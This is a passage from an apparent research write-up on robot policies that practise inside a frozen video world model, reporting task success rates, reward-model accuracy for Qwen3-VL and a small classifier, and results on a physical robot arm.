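A frozen model can therefore support learning on new tasks, although it did better after a little training on them. The gains depended on what was new about the tasks. Success rose from 20.2% to 35.8% on tasks that needed a long series of actions in fairly familiar scenes, but by only 0.8 percentage points on tasks with new objects, where the model's video predictions were also by far the worst.

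The reward can fail separately from the video model. In a test on real episodes, Qwen3-VL recognised about a quarter of the successful attempts at tasks that differed mainly in their goals, and only 61% of the attempts it judged successful were actual successes.

Wang and colleagues also tried training a small video classifier as the reward model, on the same single demonstration per task. With the frozen video model, this lowered average success from 43.4% to 31.7%, below the policy's level before practice. Using Qwen3-VL as the reward model, without the replay check for a fair comparison, raised it to 49.4%. The classifier had learned what an expert's success looks like, so it misclassified imperfect imagined attempts. A small reward head fitted to very few successes could fail in the same way.

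For tests on a physical robot arm, the video model was pretrained on existing robot recordings and then on about four hours of a person moving objects around with no particular goal. After three demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded in 60 of 120 attempts across four tasks, and after practice in the frozen model it succeeded in 86. The recordings included similar movements, such as grasping and inserting, but the scene layouts were new.
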